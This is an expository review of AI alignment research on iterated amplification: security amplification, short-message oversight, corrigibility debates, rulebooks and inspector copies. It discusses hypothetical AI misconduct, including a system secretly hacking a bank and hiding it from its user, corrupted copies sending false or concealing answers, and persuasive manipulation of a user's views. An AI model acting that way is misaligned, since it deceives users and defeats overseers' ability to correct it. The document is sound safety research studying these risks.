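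Splitting by words also helps if just thinking of the phrase causes the failure. A copy that received the letters one at a time might get as far as "not playing so", guess the rest, and fail, whereas the copy that reads only "solitaire" has no unfinished phrase to guess.

A filter that blocks the phrase would be much simpler, but someone would already have to know the phrase. Christiano wants a method that protects against weaknesses nobody has discovered, because an attacker smarter than the designers may find them first.

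### Why the copies should be unpredictable

The attacker can still try to make the copies write the phrase themselves. The copies send each other summaries and questions while they work on the email, and a carefully written email might lead one copy to put those exact three words in a message to another.

What a copy reads therefore depends on both the original input and the choices other copies made while processing it. The attacker controls only the input. If the copies vary their wording at random, the attacker has to find an email that still leads them to produce the phrase, which is presumably much harder than typing the phrase into the email.

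As an invented example, suppose a copy writing a summary has ten natural ways to express each of the three words and picks among them at random. It might write "isn't" for "not", or "a card game for one" for "solitaire". The exact phrase then comes up once in 1,000 summaries. Random wording also makes voting useful. If the attacker can send the phrase directly, voting doesn't help, because every run receives the same phrase. With random wording, three separate runs on the same email fail independently, and the chance that at least two fail is about 3 in a million.

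A long computation contains many summaries, so the phrase will eventually appear somewhere. Christiano accepts this as long as no attacker can make the phrase likely to appear at any particular point.

Random wording does not help with common phrases. If a copy fails whenever it reads "one more", the group can hardly avoid those words, and Christiano thinks little can be done for such an answerer. Security amplification, like voting, needs a fairly good starting point. He believes people are good enough, because other people can't reliably find messages that make a careful person fail.

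The work of processing a thousand-word email one word at a time can be divided among rounds, so it need not be as slow as it sounds. One round can split the email into sentences and let the copies read each one whole. The next can make reading the sentences safer by splitting them into words.

### An argument that convinces at every level

Splitting a sentence into words doesn't protect against a persuasive argument, because somebody still has to decide whether the argument is sound. Christiano supposes that an answerer's beliefs reliably become more accurate when it reads arguments written by people. But arguments written by a more powerful intelligence might be "unreasonably compelling", able to convince the answerer of almost anything, true or not.

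He hopes that copies can judge an argument without reading all of it. Suppose a supplier argues by email that Ruth's company should sign a contract today, because the price rises tomorrow and the company will need the product anyway. A copy sees only the question "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" and a description of each part, such as "[b] is a claim about what the company will need". Without seeing the email's urgent tone, it can ask whether a need and a deadline are enough to justify signing, and notice that nobody has asked about other suppliers.

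This leaves open whether people can judge arguments this way at all and, if they can, whether doing so would make them safer. Christiano thought experiments with human volunteers could settle much of this without waiting for more powerful AI.

He uses a test based on looking back to say when an argument is unreasonably compelling. If someone credible tells Ruth that she will hear an argument from a certain source, evaluate it correctly and come to believe its conclusion, she may as well accept the conclusion now. But if she could see exactly how she will evaluate the argument and would not think it should persuade her, her evaluation is faulty.

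A convincing argument might survive a more abstract check because one of its steps is persuasive when it shouldn't be, in which case another round can split that step further. It might also survive because the copies misjudge whether its sequence of steps should convince anyone.

Christiano worries more about the faulty check. An attacker might construct an argument that convinces a reader and still seems convincing when she looks at a summary of her evaluation, then at a summary of how she judged that summary, and so on. He calls this a kind of fixed point, since another round leaves the argument just as convincing. If such an argument exists, no number of rounds of security amplification can make an attack harder than finding that argument.

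Christiano doubts that an argument like this would be plainly wrong, and he found it very hard to think of an example. If Ruth approves of her reasoning no matter how closely she examines it, the argument may have convinced her for reasons she endorses, and it is not obvious in what sense it has fooled her.

His doubt would be easier to share if different people did the checks. A copy of Ruth who sees only the outline of an argument has the same blind spots about outlines as Ruth. Committed followers of an ideology can often explain at length why they were right to be convinced, and would presumably approve of an accurate summary of their conversion. A copy that has not read the argument is a better judge than a convert, but the attacker needs only a flaw that the two share.

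### Reactions that nobody can break down

People can't explain how they make some judgements. Ruth might answer a question within twenty seconds and be right nearly every time, but be unable to explain how she did it. Meta-execution cannot split such questions any further, and an attacker could make an important decision depend on one that she gets badly wrong. Christiano gives the example of someone who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and answers irrationally.

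Even then, he argues, the other copies can limit the damage. They can put the question to several copies with details changed at random, such as a fine instead of torture, and compare the answers. They can examine an outline of the question for signs that gut feeling will be unreliable. They can also treat a copy's reaction to the thought experiment, such as the belief that doing X is extremely important, as evidence about the question without having to act on it.

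If a reaction survives all this, Christiano is no longer sure what would make it a flaw. He gives the same reply about arguments, and it has the same weakness, because an intuition can be wrong about every version of a question. The remedies also depend on the panicking copy reporting its reaction honestly, which it may not do if it believes it will suffer unless it sends a particular answer. Splitting makes deception harder, because the copy has seen only a small part of the problem and may not know what the others will do with its reply.

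### Why smaller pieces might be safer

*Universality and security amplification* gives a more general reason for hope. If copies can always split a complex question into simpler ones, and if the simplest questions are all safe, then no copy will ever see the whole of an attack that would work on a single person.

Complexity here is a measure of rarity. Christiano imagines picking questions at random by a mixture of well-meaning methods. Half the time, the method is to pick another question at random and take one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If the whole process produces a question Q with probability µ(Q), the complexity of Q is

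k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so the rarer the question, the more complex it is.

A subquestion is simpler than its parents if enough different parents lead to it. "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about whether [a] helped to cause the Great Depression, or from one about whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Suppose each parent has 16 subquestions. Because the process picks a subquestion only half the time, a parent contributes 1/32 of its own probability to each. The subquestion is therefore more common than any of its parents, as long as no parent has more than 1/32 of the parents' total probability. Someone who sees only the subquestion should find it hard to guess the original question, and pointers such as [a] make it harder by hiding the names.

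The simplest questions still have to be safe, and Christiano proposes to test them directly. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about 2 million a year. If they aim for questions that seem likely to cause trouble, he guesses they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by picking at random, which would make their year's work equivalent to testing 20 million to 2 billion random questions. He would be surprised if a search of that size turned up an attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He feels fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contain no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

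The proposed test is useful because it covers common questions, which are what splitting is supposed to leave. A question that comes up once in 10 million draws would appear about ten times in 100 million. But Christiano says his definition of complexity can't be the right one, and nobody has shown that real questions keep getting simpler as people split them. Safe pieces also don't guarantee that what the copies build from them is safe.

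### Well-behaved members of a badly behaved group

An answerer is corrigible if it tries to help the user while keeping the user informed and in control. *Universality and security amplification* acknowledges that a group of corrigible members is not necessarily corrigible.

One danger is that some habits that spread from copy to copy could become powerful patterns that pursue their own goals through the group. The copies might also combine harmless questions into something dangerous. For example, one copy asks what the user wants and gets a description of the user's values. Another asks which action is best according to that description. Together, these questions produce a system that pursues its own guess about the user's values, even if that guess is wrong, and has no reason to let the user correct it.

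Christiano thinks designers can probably deal with the spreading patterns by applying security and reliability amplification to whole groups, though he finds the subject confusing and says the tools for analysing it are missing. For the innocent questions, he accepts that the person the model imitates has to know which kinds of optimisation take control away from users, because good sense alone is not enough. He is relying on future theoretical work to identify those kinds.

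One commenter objected more bluntly that security amplification sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, which would not necessarily behave well itself. In a separate discussion, Wei Dai was more hopeful about such groups than people who judged them by real organisations, and another commenter agreed, for two reasons. First, employees often do not share their organisation's goals. Second, because the group consists of copies of one model, designers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once, while a human organisation has to teach it to every new member.

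However, shared goals do not remove all the difficulty of working together. A critic of this optimism described two cases in which people trusted each other and wanted the same things, yet still had to do slow, detailed work to find out what problems an action would cause for somebody else. The difficulty may be worse in meta-execution, which is designed so that the copies see very little of each other's work.

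A sharper version of the objection, based on computer science, came from a contest Christiano held for criticisms of his approach. Messages and pointers can represent the memory of any computer, so a group that uses them could in principle run any program. An attacker could try to write an input that makes the group run the attacker's program, with each copy performing one small, harmless-looking step. Hackers who can't change the code on a machine already do something similar with ordinary software, by making it run existing fragments in an order its programmers never intended.

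Such an attack does not corrupt any copy, so protecting each copy does not stop it. William Saunders added that splitting the input may help the attacker, because a copy that sees only a small piece is less likely to recognise a malicious program. The argument does not prove that every group is vulnerable. An email program can display a message without executing it, even though the computer it runs on can run any program. But the people who write email programs have to work to prevent messages from being executed, and copies of the model would have to take similar care with every kind of input.

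When Christiano said that he mostly hoped to fix flaws in the overseer through security amplification, Wei Dai replied that he had already assumed it would work. He was worried about flaws that meta-execution itself introduces. Breaking a task into subtasks is much like writing a program, and programmers make mistakes. Christiano's proposal covers only flaws that come from the human, so mistakes in the decomposition would need a separate remedy even if the proposal succeeds completely.

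Mistakes in a tree are also harder to find than mistakes in a program. A person debugging translation software can notice that a sentence sounds wrong and trace the fault back through the code. Copies that never see a whole sentence can't do this. Even when they know that the final answer is wrong, they have to find out where the error began. In the tree of 19,531 questions, following the worst subanswer down from the top would mean checking only 30 answers, five at each of six levels. But if a parent may have combined good subanswers badly, or several small errors may have added up, there is no single path to follow, and a complete check means going through the whole tree.

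### What Christiano concedes

Splitting questions does not remove flaws that come from training. A model can fail on inputs that would not trouble any person, as the hospital's X-ray model does, and making the imitated person more secure does not fix those failures. Designers also can't use security amplification to protect an overseer from a model she is still training. Each round ends by distilling a new model, so she already needs a way to see what that model is doing.

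Christiano also expected it to be hard to tell whether meta-execution improves security, even if it works. He suggested an experiment in which one person plays every copy. The experimenters choose a simple idea, and the person must make decisions through pointers and short messages without ever encountering it, while someone else writes inputs meant to expose them to it. He had spent part of a summer testing meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer, which left him more optimistic about splitting arguments but undecided whether it was a practical way to automate programming.

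He published the proposal in October 2016 and later added a note in which he still called the basic approach plausible, but wrote that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He did not explain why. The closest thing to a reason in his later writing is that people have some skills they can't break into parts. For example, someone who has learned French from thousands of examples may be able to translate a sentence only by reading all of it, and a group whose members each see one word loses that skill.

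## Short messages and the knowledge they lose

Meta-execution keeps any one copy from reading a whole message, but it doesn't specify how much a copy may read at once. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, used this limit to distinguish two versions of IDA and called them high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight.

In high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between fifteen minutes and a day for each question. She reads as much as she can in that time, including the answers to any questions she delegates, and designers mainly need her to be trying to help. In low-bandwidth oversight, she can read only inputs from a fixed, finite list, including both the question she receives and the answers to any questions she delegates. She can pass on other material without reading it.

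Saunders had mostly pictured high-bandwidth oversight until he read *Universality and security amplification* and became convinced that Christiano was relying on low-bandwidth oversight. The difference affects how much confidence IDA deserves. People who find the method plausible often imagine a large team of sensible researchers dividing up the work, which is high-bandwidth oversight. Christiano's optimism was about the low-bandwidth version, so Saunders warned readers not to count it as extra support for the high-bandwidth one.

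### How short a safe message would have to be

Designers can use Christiano's measure of complexity, k(Q) = −log µ(Q), to draw up the list of questions an answerer will accept. Here µ(Q) is the probability that a random draw produces the question Q. With base-2 logarithms the measure is in bits, and each extra bit halves that probability. Probabilities add up to one, so at most a billion questions can each have a probability of one in a billion or more. Since log₂(10⁹) ≈ 30, an answerer who accepts only questions of up to about 30 bits has at most a billion to deal with.

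The measure also applies to whoever chooses the questions. Christiano defines the complexity of a source η as the largest value of

log(η(Q) / µ(Q)),

which is roughly the number of bits of selection that the source applies to ordinary questions. Suppose an attacker draws N questions at random and sends the most harmful one. No question is more than N times as likely to arrive as it was before, so the attacker's complexity is at most log N. That is about 20 bits for the worst of a million questions and 40 bits for the worst of a trillion. The 100 million random questions that Christiano felt fairly safe about correspond to 27 bits, which is enough to cover the first search but not the second.

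Saunders converted the range between that guess and Christiano's unsafe one, 10³⁰, into familiar units. The range corresponds to two to seven words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000, five to twenty lowercase letters, or 6 to 24 pixels of a picture with sixteen shades of grey.

| What an answerer may receive | Different messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any question within Christiano's "fairly safe" guess | 10⁸ | 27 |
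| Any of the billion most common questions | 10⁹ | 30 |
| Any six words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10²⁴ | 80 |
| Any question within Christiano's "quite unsafe" guess | 10³⁰ | 100 |
| Any 280 characters from 26 letters and a space | 10⁴⁰⁰ | 1,330 |

Every ten extra bits multiply the number of possible messages by about a thousand, so there are a million billion times as many possible six-word messages as there are questions in the list of a billion.

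A later defence of IDA nevertheless estimated that the longest message sure to be safe is about six common English words, and credited the estimate to Christiano, citing Saunders's post. The post doesn't contain that figure, and Christiano had said he was unsure about everything between his two guesses. The defence's own argument is that it is hard to see how six ordinary words could change a thoughtful researcher's goals. Readers can test this intuition by recalling the shortest argument that ever changed their mind about a moral question.

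Whether six words fall within the guessed safe limit of 27 bits depends on who picks them. Typical English is so predictable that, by Saunders's conversion, ten words of it stay within the limit. But a corrupted answerer doesn't have to write typical English. If it can choose any six words from the dictionary, its message can carry 80 bits, most of the way to the amount Christiano guessed was unsafe. The appeal to memory has a similar weakness, because hardly anyone has received a short message that somebody selected from trillions for its effect on them.

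Six words are also enough for a threat. Many careful people would change what they do if they read "We have your daughter. Say nothing" and believed it. The best argument for the limit may be that six words are too few to include proof that the threat is real.

### What the limit stops and what it lets through

Suppose one of Ruth's copies reads a four-page proof that contains a threat, and gives in to it. If messages can be any length, she can attach the proof to her answer. Her parent reads it, gives in too, and attaches it to the next answer up, and both of them can send it down to every copy they consult. Saunders says this kind of spread is why high-bandwidth oversight can't grow safely. A six-word limit prevents the copy who found the proof from passing it on.

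A limit on message length doesn't stop a corrupted copy from giving a false answer. The lie can be as short as "No fault found", or a single bit if the parent expects a yes or no. The copy could also try to send a signal that other copies of the model respond to but people don't notice. Short messages may keep one corrupted subtree from becoming many, but the parent still has to catch the false answer.

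If the limit covers only the messages between copies, each copy can still read anything that turns up in her own research, including the four-page proof. Low-bandwidth oversight restricts everything a copy reads, so it is also meant to keep the first copy from being corrupted.

Critics have objected that limiting the length of each message doesn't limit the total length of a series. The first message only has to make the parent curious enough to ask for more. A 300-word argument fits into fifty messages of six words, and the parent would ask for each one herself.

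This defeats a limit on each message, but not a limit on everything a copy has read so far. A fixed list of inputs seems to require a total limit, because a copy's reaction to the fiftieth message depends on the previous forty-nine. Such a limit is far more severe, though. If Ruth's copy has 30 bits for one question and five answers, each of the six gets 5 bits, enough to pick out one of 32 possibilities. She could learn that the best restaurant is number 17 on a list, but she couldn't read the list's description of it. She would have to handle everything else through pointers that she doesn't open.

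### An answerer who forgets French

Because the list is finite, designers could record what the person does with every input in a lookup table and use the table in her place. Saunders used this possibility to test people's intuitions. At 30 seconds an entry, a table of 100 million entries would take about 417 working years of 2,000 hours, so 400 staff who answered as she would could finish it in a little over a year. Inspectors could then check each entry before anyone used the table. But anyone who doubts that a table of short replies, consulted repeatedly, could design a sewer system should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

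Christiano accepts that using short messages reduces ability. It replaces the original person with what he calls an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. After enough rounds of amplification, a group of these overseers may know no French and only be able to suggest that the user consult a dictionary.

He thinks this could be acceptable if the group remains universal, meaning that enough copies working together can reach any level of capability, apart from facts they have no way of knowing. The group could then relearn French from the dictionary and human translators, and store what it learned outside any single copy. He points out that if people are universal at all, some set of questions must be enough to keep the group universal, since all the questions a person could put into words in a lifetime would be enough. Nobody knows whether a billion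 questions would be. If amplification works well, he gives even odds on whether it will use a small core of reasoning that researchers understand explicitly or a messy one learned from people.

A processor can run any program using only a small set of simple instructions, which is some encouragement for low-bandwidth oversight, but somebody has to write the program. Saunders thinks low-bandwidth oversight therefore loses one of IDA's main attractions, that a machine would pick up human common sense by imitating people. People would instead have to work out how to reason in explicit steps, and the machine would learn those steps.

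It is hard to say how much human skill survives such a translation into steps. Christiano tried it with pictures, in a game suggested by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate. Two players argue about what an image shows. A player might support "it's a cat" with a claim about pointed ears, then support that claim with one about two lines meeting at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed an honest player could win quite easily, and that a group could recognise images by following the same argument from the pixels up.

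A commenter replied that this works only for differences people can describe. Most people can tell apart photographs of two friends who look alike, but could not say from memory how they differ. A player who can't name the feature has no claim to break down into smaller ones.

Another commenter thought the whole method might depend on whether explicit reasoning in small steps, given very large resources, can match what a person does by intuition. If it can, losing intuition only means using more resources, but if it can't, IDA has serious problems. He expected explicit reasoning to do well on many kinds of problem, but on reflection became less sure, because the tasks would be so small that the group would need an enormous amount of structure to connect them.

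### Dai's dilemma

Losing French is an inconvenience, but Wei Dai (2018) argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that the same process would also remove the knowledge that makes an answerer safe.

Dai suggests that a person's sense of how to be corrigible may be like a translator's knowledge of French, which is stored in brain connections she can't inspect and is usable only on whole tasks. An answerer uses that sense when she works out what the user means by a request and breaks it into smaller tasks. If other copies of her have already split up the request and its background, she never receives an input that would trigger this knowledge.

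Dai describes what he thinks he does when he tries to be corrigible, to show how much of it is hidden. He builds a picture of the user from everything he knows about that person and about people in general, and uses it to understand the request. Then he looks for a course of action that balances the request as stated against the user's values and, above all, keeps the user in control. He can name these stages, but he can't write down the knowledge of people that the first relies on or the judgement the balancing requires.

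Short messages also impair understanding. Most sentences could mean several things, and a reader with a shallow grasp of the language often doesn't notice. Suppose a user asks for "somewhere quiet" to have lunch with a sister who has just lost her job. A person who reads the whole request will think about privacy and price. A copy that receives only "rank [a] by how quiet they are" will rank restaurants by noise, and may put an empty and very expensive one at the top. Dai calls the result an overly literal overseer. It misreads requests without realising it, so it won't know when to ask for clarification.

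Answerers who read large pieces of input can use everything they know about people, but a dangerous input may corrupt them. Limiting them to small pieces reduces that risk, but they lose much of the knowledge that would make them helpful.

Christiano's remedy for lost French was to relearn it from outside sources. A sufficiently amplified group could likewise study how people use language and what they mean by "helpful", from books, recordings and questions to human advisers, before it splits any real task. Dai has two objections. First, the small-scale answerers would by then do little except follow instructions literally, so it is unclear why anyone would use them instead of training an ordinary machine-learning system on the same material. Second, the same dilemma applies to the advisers. Showing them large pieces may corrupt them, and the group would then learn a corrupted version of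 helpfulness, while small pieces won't draw out all that they know.

Dai concluded that corrigibility can't be learned safely, or at least that he couldn't see how. His *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, from November 2025, still links to the 2018 post. In that post he left open whether better methods of splitting exist, and the argument depends on an analogy that nobody has confirmed. Helpfulness might need much less hidden knowledge than French does. A foreign visitor who knows little of the local language and customs can still be honest, ask before acting, and stop when told to.

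### Blunders and betrayals

In the comments on his post, Dai gave the example of a user who asks an AI system to make some money. The system hacks into a bank undetected because it doesn't know that the user would think this wrong. Christiano replied that he did not count this as incorrigible. The system would be incorrigible if it had kept the hack secret because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it, or if it had weakened the usual ways of informing the user. A system has to do such things on purpose, so he thought designers had a much better chance of preventing them than of preventing every misunderstanding.

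Christiano classed the bank case as a failure of competence that is easy enough to avoid, and he thought the user would still be able to put things right. On this view, low-bandwidth answerers have to be corrigible from the start but may begin with a poor understanding of people. He hoped for a core of reasoning that never works against the user as it grows, and that with amplification gets better at tasks such as modelling the user and noticing ambiguity.

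Saunders also replied, making a similar distinction between two kinds of corrigibility. A system has "intent corrigibility" if it never deliberately aims at bad outcomes, and "consequence corrigibility" if its actions leave the user in control. He believed that IDA has to guarantee intent corrigibility even in the worst case, but needs consequence corrigibility only on average, as part of being generally competent. Answerers who see a lot of information might be competent but lack intent corrigibility, while those who see very little might have good intent but be too incompetent to keep the user in control. He was unsure whether any amount of information in between would give enough of both.

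The distinction's two defenders disagreed about the bank example. Saunders counted it as a failure of intent, because the system had relied too heavily on a rough model of the user's morals when it could have asked. His example of a failure of consequence was a system that underestimates the police when its user approves of the hack as long as it doesn't lead to jail. If the defenders disagree about the standard example, an answerer with only a few words to go on will struggle to apply the distinction.

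Dai acknowledged misunderstanding what Christiano meant by corrigibility and added a note to his post. Christiano called the post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work. The narrower meaning answers the claim in Dai's title, but much of his worry remains, even if it is no longer about corrigibility. He asked what happens when such a system reaches roughly human ability and still lacks the knowledge that people use to understand each other. It would have to either refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano doubted that the system would be more dangerous overall, because understanding the user is only one of the things that make an assistant safe, and he saw no particular reason why the system should be worse at this than at other tasks.

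Zhukeepa, another commenter, gave an example of a mistake that is hard to correct. An awkward friend goes on dates with clever replies written on slips of paper, and reads from them when he is stuck. It is easy to tell him to stop, but much harder to explain what is wrong with the slips well enough that he avoids similar mistakes. Christiano agreed that people have a great deal of this hard-to-explain knowledge. He denied that a system needs it to be safe, because subtle misunderstandings that end in catastrophe seemed rare to him. Zhukeepa thought they would be the normal result of giving such a system broad, open-ended work. They disagreed about safety because they disagreed about how common such misunderstandings would be, and neither had data on this.

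### Putting the right question

If answerers can't rely on instinct, someone has to train them. Saunders argued that training is more promising than it sounds because the list of inputs is finite. A person with fifteen minutes may miss an ambiguity, but AI researchers could spend years studying the list and then teach her, along with her assistants, to find it.

Dai replied that the people would then be "human transistors", carrying out an algorithm somebody else had written. If researchers can spell out how to understand a user in steps that small, they could program a computer to do it. Christiano saw two reasons to use amplification anyway. People can do more with a small input than hand-written code can. More importantly, the algorithm may work but be far too slow to run, and amplification and distillation could turn it into something fast enough to compete with other AI systems. That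 answers Dai's question about the purpose of the method, but researchers would still have to write the algorithm, which is the hardest part.

A dispute about one example shows how exact the instructions would have to be. *Universality and security amplification* warned against asking what the user wants and then which behaviour is best according to those values. Christiano later explained that a copy should instead ask what it should do given its best guess about the user's values. A copy that treats the description of those values as a guess has a reason to find out more and to accept correction, while one that treats it as the goal does not. Saunders and Dai had both misread the original example, and Dai estimated that more than 80% of readers had too, even though they all had the whole paragraph in front of them.

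Christiano would apply the same care to small errands. In his view, a copy should ask for the fastest corrigible way to make the user some toast, or for the method together with its pros and cons, but never just for the fastest way. He thought this would require a larger tree for the same performance. In low-bandwidth oversight, the added words also use up part of a very short message.

One suggestion was to have a high-bandwidth tree do the difficult design work, such as writing the core of reasoning, or even act as the person whom the low-bandwidth system imitates. A sceptic answered that a corrupted tree might return a design with a hidden attack, which would then corrupt the people checking it. The reply was that a tree of 10²⁰ questions might be almost certain to go wrong, while one of 10¹⁵ was safe and still large enough for the job. If one question in 10¹⁸ is dangerous, the larger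 tree contains about a hundred dangerous questions, and the smaller one has about a one in a thousand chance of containing any. The smaller tree is safer if dangerous questions arise by chance, but not if an attacker can put one into either tree.

### Whether caution repairs itself

Small losses of knowledge would matter less if a corrigible system tended to notice and repair them. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, explains why he expects this. It considers a chain of well-meaning assistants, each delegating to the next. If each passed on 99% of what the user cares about, the hundredth would be working with about 37%. Christiano therefore wants each assistant to have good intentions and be extremely cautious about whether it is really helping, rather than to preserve an exact picture of the user's wishes. When unsure, an assistant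 would ask whoever is above it.

Christiano's intuition is that this caution has a simple core that people can teach, and that it strengthens itself, because a cautious assistant wants to learn how it might be going wrong. The FAQ compares this to the way people who care about the truth and know they have blind spots get better at finding them. Such an assistant can get many details of the user's values wrong and still recognise that the user would object to a nuclear war. The FAQ also concedes that corrigibility may be impossible to learn safely, or may not repair itself, and that in either case Christiano would be far more pessimistic about his whole plan.

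The overly literal answerer is a problem for this account. Caution leads an answerer to ask only when something seems doubtful, and a literal answerer doesn't see that a sentence has a second meaning. A rule to ask about everything would help, but nobody could use an assistant that checked every word.

It is also unclear what the caution should protect. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagines a valet whose elderly employer wants to look through the family albums before dividing his fortune among his grandnephews. The employer won't have time for all the photographs, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which ones go on top. A fair sample would be better, but what counts as fair depends on what the employer cares about, and he says he values kindness but also enjoys flattery. Armstrong argues that a list of forbidden tricks won't settle such cases, because a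 capable enough AI could talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. Designers would have to judge the outcome instead, which requires knowing the user's real values.

Christiano answered in the comments that the user can ask the system what it is trying to achieve. If it replies that it wants to change the user's mind, the user can tell it not to. If it lies, follow-up questions will force it to tell an elaborate set of further lies, and he thought the line between that and honest behaviour was clear enough to base a definition on. This test is harder to run under low-bandwidth oversight, because a copy that has seen only "which of [a] and [b] is larger?" can honestly say it doesn't know what the conversation is for. The user would have to question the whole group of copies, and the group would have to piece together an answer.

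Dai pointed out that even an honest system can lead a user to a mistaken moral view. It might openly offer to lay out the arguments for and against some view, but have a lopsided understanding of moral philosophy and present the arguments very persuasively. The user could ask any number of questions, get honest answers and still end up mistaken. The system would then respect the new view, since Christiano wants it to defer to the user's current views. Christiano agreed that corrigibility doesn't protect against this, and treated it as a separate and less urgent problem.

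### What experiments could settle

Much of this argument is about what people can do with small pieces of a task, and volunteers could test that without any AI. Dai sent his post to Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, hoping to prompt such experiments. Ought was then investigating whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them up, with each person seeing only part of the work. One of Saunders's examples of the challenge is a mathematics textbook problem given to a group of people who don't know the subject and have fifteen minutes each with the book.

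Experiments of this kind test high-bandwidth oversight, and Saunders explained how their results would apply to low-bandwidth oversight. If people can't solve the problem in pieces that take fifteen minutes to read, they won't solve it in pieces of six words, so a failure would count against both versions. A success would show only that the first stage of splitting works, and somebody would still have to split each fifteen-minute piece into tiny ones and find out what was lost. Volunteers who receive tiny pieces may also use their lifetime's experience of language to guess the context that the pieces were supposed to hide.

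Christiano expected amplification experiments to show concretely how complex tasks can be broken into parts, and where a particular way of splitting them introduces aims the user never had. Dai doubted that a project like Ought could answer his main question of how much an impoverished answerer can safely learn about helping people. He thought clear results on that would require a great deal of amplification. Christiano believed researchers could resolve most of the uncertainty about the pure version of his plan before very powerful AI arrives, though he saw a significant risk that the answer would be discouraging. The messier versions would be harder to judge in advance, because nobody could predict which of the pure version's difficulties would cause trouble in practice.

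## Rules, refusals and inspectors inside the tree

Splitting questions and shortening messages both limit what an answerer reads. Designers could instead control how she responds to what she reads, by giving her rules or having somebody check her work. Human organisations have long relied on both methods.

### What a rulebook changes

Ruth's answers to sample questions define a function from possible questions to possible answers. This function is f₀ when she works alone, f₁ when she has one level of assistants, and fₙ after n rounds of amplification. HCH is the limit of these functions as n grows. The functions include her replies to questions that would corrupt her, so a model that learned fₙ perfectly would also mislead its users whenever she would.

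One defence of IDA proposes giving the person a rulebook before anyone collects training data. It forbids her to run an unconstrained search over possible computations, since the result could be a program with aims of its own. It may also tell her to answer political and decision-theoretic questions by saying that she can't answer safely. The model then learns a different function,

f′ₙ : Q → A ∪ {⊥},

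where ⊥ stands for a refusal. Many questions that fₙ would have tackled now lead to ⊥. The new function is less capable, and the defence accepts this as the price of safety.

One clear advantage of a refusal over a false answer is that the parent can recognize it. If the copy looking into diets sends ⊥, Ruth knows she still has to ask about them.

But refusals add up in a large tree. If the rules block one question in 1,000, the tree of 19,531 questions will contain about 20 refusals. If every parent needed all five subanswers and refused whenever one was missing, the top question would get an answer about three times in a billion (0.999 to the power 19,531). Parents therefore have to work around missing answers, and the easiest way is often to reword the forbidden question.

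The rule also takes effect only after an answerer has read a question, since she has to read it to recognise it as political. It can stop her from thinking about the question further but can't protect her from text that does its damage on first reading. Somebody else would have to screen the question, and one suggestion is to have two AI systems debate whether it is safe to read. A turned answerer could also use the rule to conceal a fault in a beam without claiming that the beam is sound. She could send ⊥ and leave her parent to guess whether she is being careful or dishonest.

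### Rules that have to hold in new cases

Defenders of rulebooks argue that the writers can ban whole areas without knowing where in them the danger lies, so they don't need to foresee every danger. A ban on decision theory, for instance, works even if nobody has found the argument that contains a threat.

This helps only if the danger stays inside the banned areas. The copy of Ruth who found a threat in a proof was checking a model of the world for bad consequences, which is ordinary, responsible research. Of the bans, only the one on searches might have stopped her, and only if it covered theorem provers. A theorem prover searches an enormous space of possible proofs, but banning it would take a standard tool away from every answerer working on mathematics.

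The defence also assumes that a model trained on a person who keeps the rules will keep them in new situations. Critics object that a later situation may offer a stronger reason to break a rule than anything in the training data. The data would fit equally well a model that always obeys and one that obeys until enough is at stake. It is also unclear whether designers should want a model that always obeys, because a sensible person ought to overrule any fixed rulebook in some cases.

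The proposer agreed that a model would struggle to infer the right behaviour there. He had come to think that IDA depends on already having a good way to make sure a model has learned what its designers intended, such as very powerful inspection tools, and this worried him. This is a large concession because, without such tools, the rules constrain only the person who supplied the data, and designers can't check whether the model has really learned them.

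### Subjects the tree would refuse

Critics also asked what would happen to moral and social progress if the most capable adviser available refused to discuss anything political. Many people worry that technology is advancing faster than the wisdom to use it, and a tree that answers engineering questions but not political ones would presumably widen the gap. Users can't always avoid decision theory either. A rival or possible partner might present them with a decision-theoretic problem, as a threat or an offer, and they would have to respond without the tree's help.

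The proposer was willing to give up political questions. He thinks people reason so badly about politics that the first system should stick to research they are good at, and that a safer second system could help with politics later. Decision theory worried him more. His only reply was that he hoped answerers would avoid its most dangerous parts. He called this inadequate and said the subject needed its own project.

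His plan for politics also assumes that political questions can wait for the second system, but someone has to decide who may use the first system, and for what, as soon as it exists.

### Inspectors who read the same page

Rules rely on the answerer to police herself, and she may stop once she is corrupted. Inspection gives that job to someone else. In its simplest form, sometimes called thought policing, a second copy reads each answerer's notes and messages for signs of bad faith, and the program removes any node that fails.

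In the tree of 19,531 questions, an answerer who fails once in 10,000 questions will fail about twice on average. If inspectors catch 99% of these failures, the expected number that get through falls to about 0.02, and the chance that at least one gets through falls from 86% to about 2%. Inspecting every node once doubles the total work to the equivalent of 39,062 answers, if each inspection takes as much work as an answer.

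Inspectors also wrongly condemn sound answers. If they do this to one sound answer in 1,000, they will remove about 20 good answers along with the two bad ones. About ten out of eleven removals would then be false alarms, and anyone who looked into the removals might reasonably start to ignore them.

The bigger problem is that the 99% figure depends on the inspector being unaffected by whatever made the answerer fail. But the inspector is another copy of the same person and has to read the same text. Suppose the failures come from questions that corrupt nine readers in ten. The inspector then catches at most one failure in ten, which leaves about 1.8 of the original two, and she certifies the rest as sound. As with answerers, a majority vote among three such inspectors would do slightly worse than one.

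An inspector is therefore useful against a dangerous question only if she differs from the answerer in a relevant way. She might be a different person, see the text in a different form, or have much more time and help.

### A tree that checks itself

*Universality and consequentialism within HCH* (2019), which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, describes Christiano's more elaborate version of inspection. This version changes how the checker treats the text and how much help the checker has. It is aimed at patterns that pursue their own goals through a group of well-meaning copies. In a tree of perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ copies, ideas would compete, and the resulting selection should be much stronger than the evolution that produced humans.

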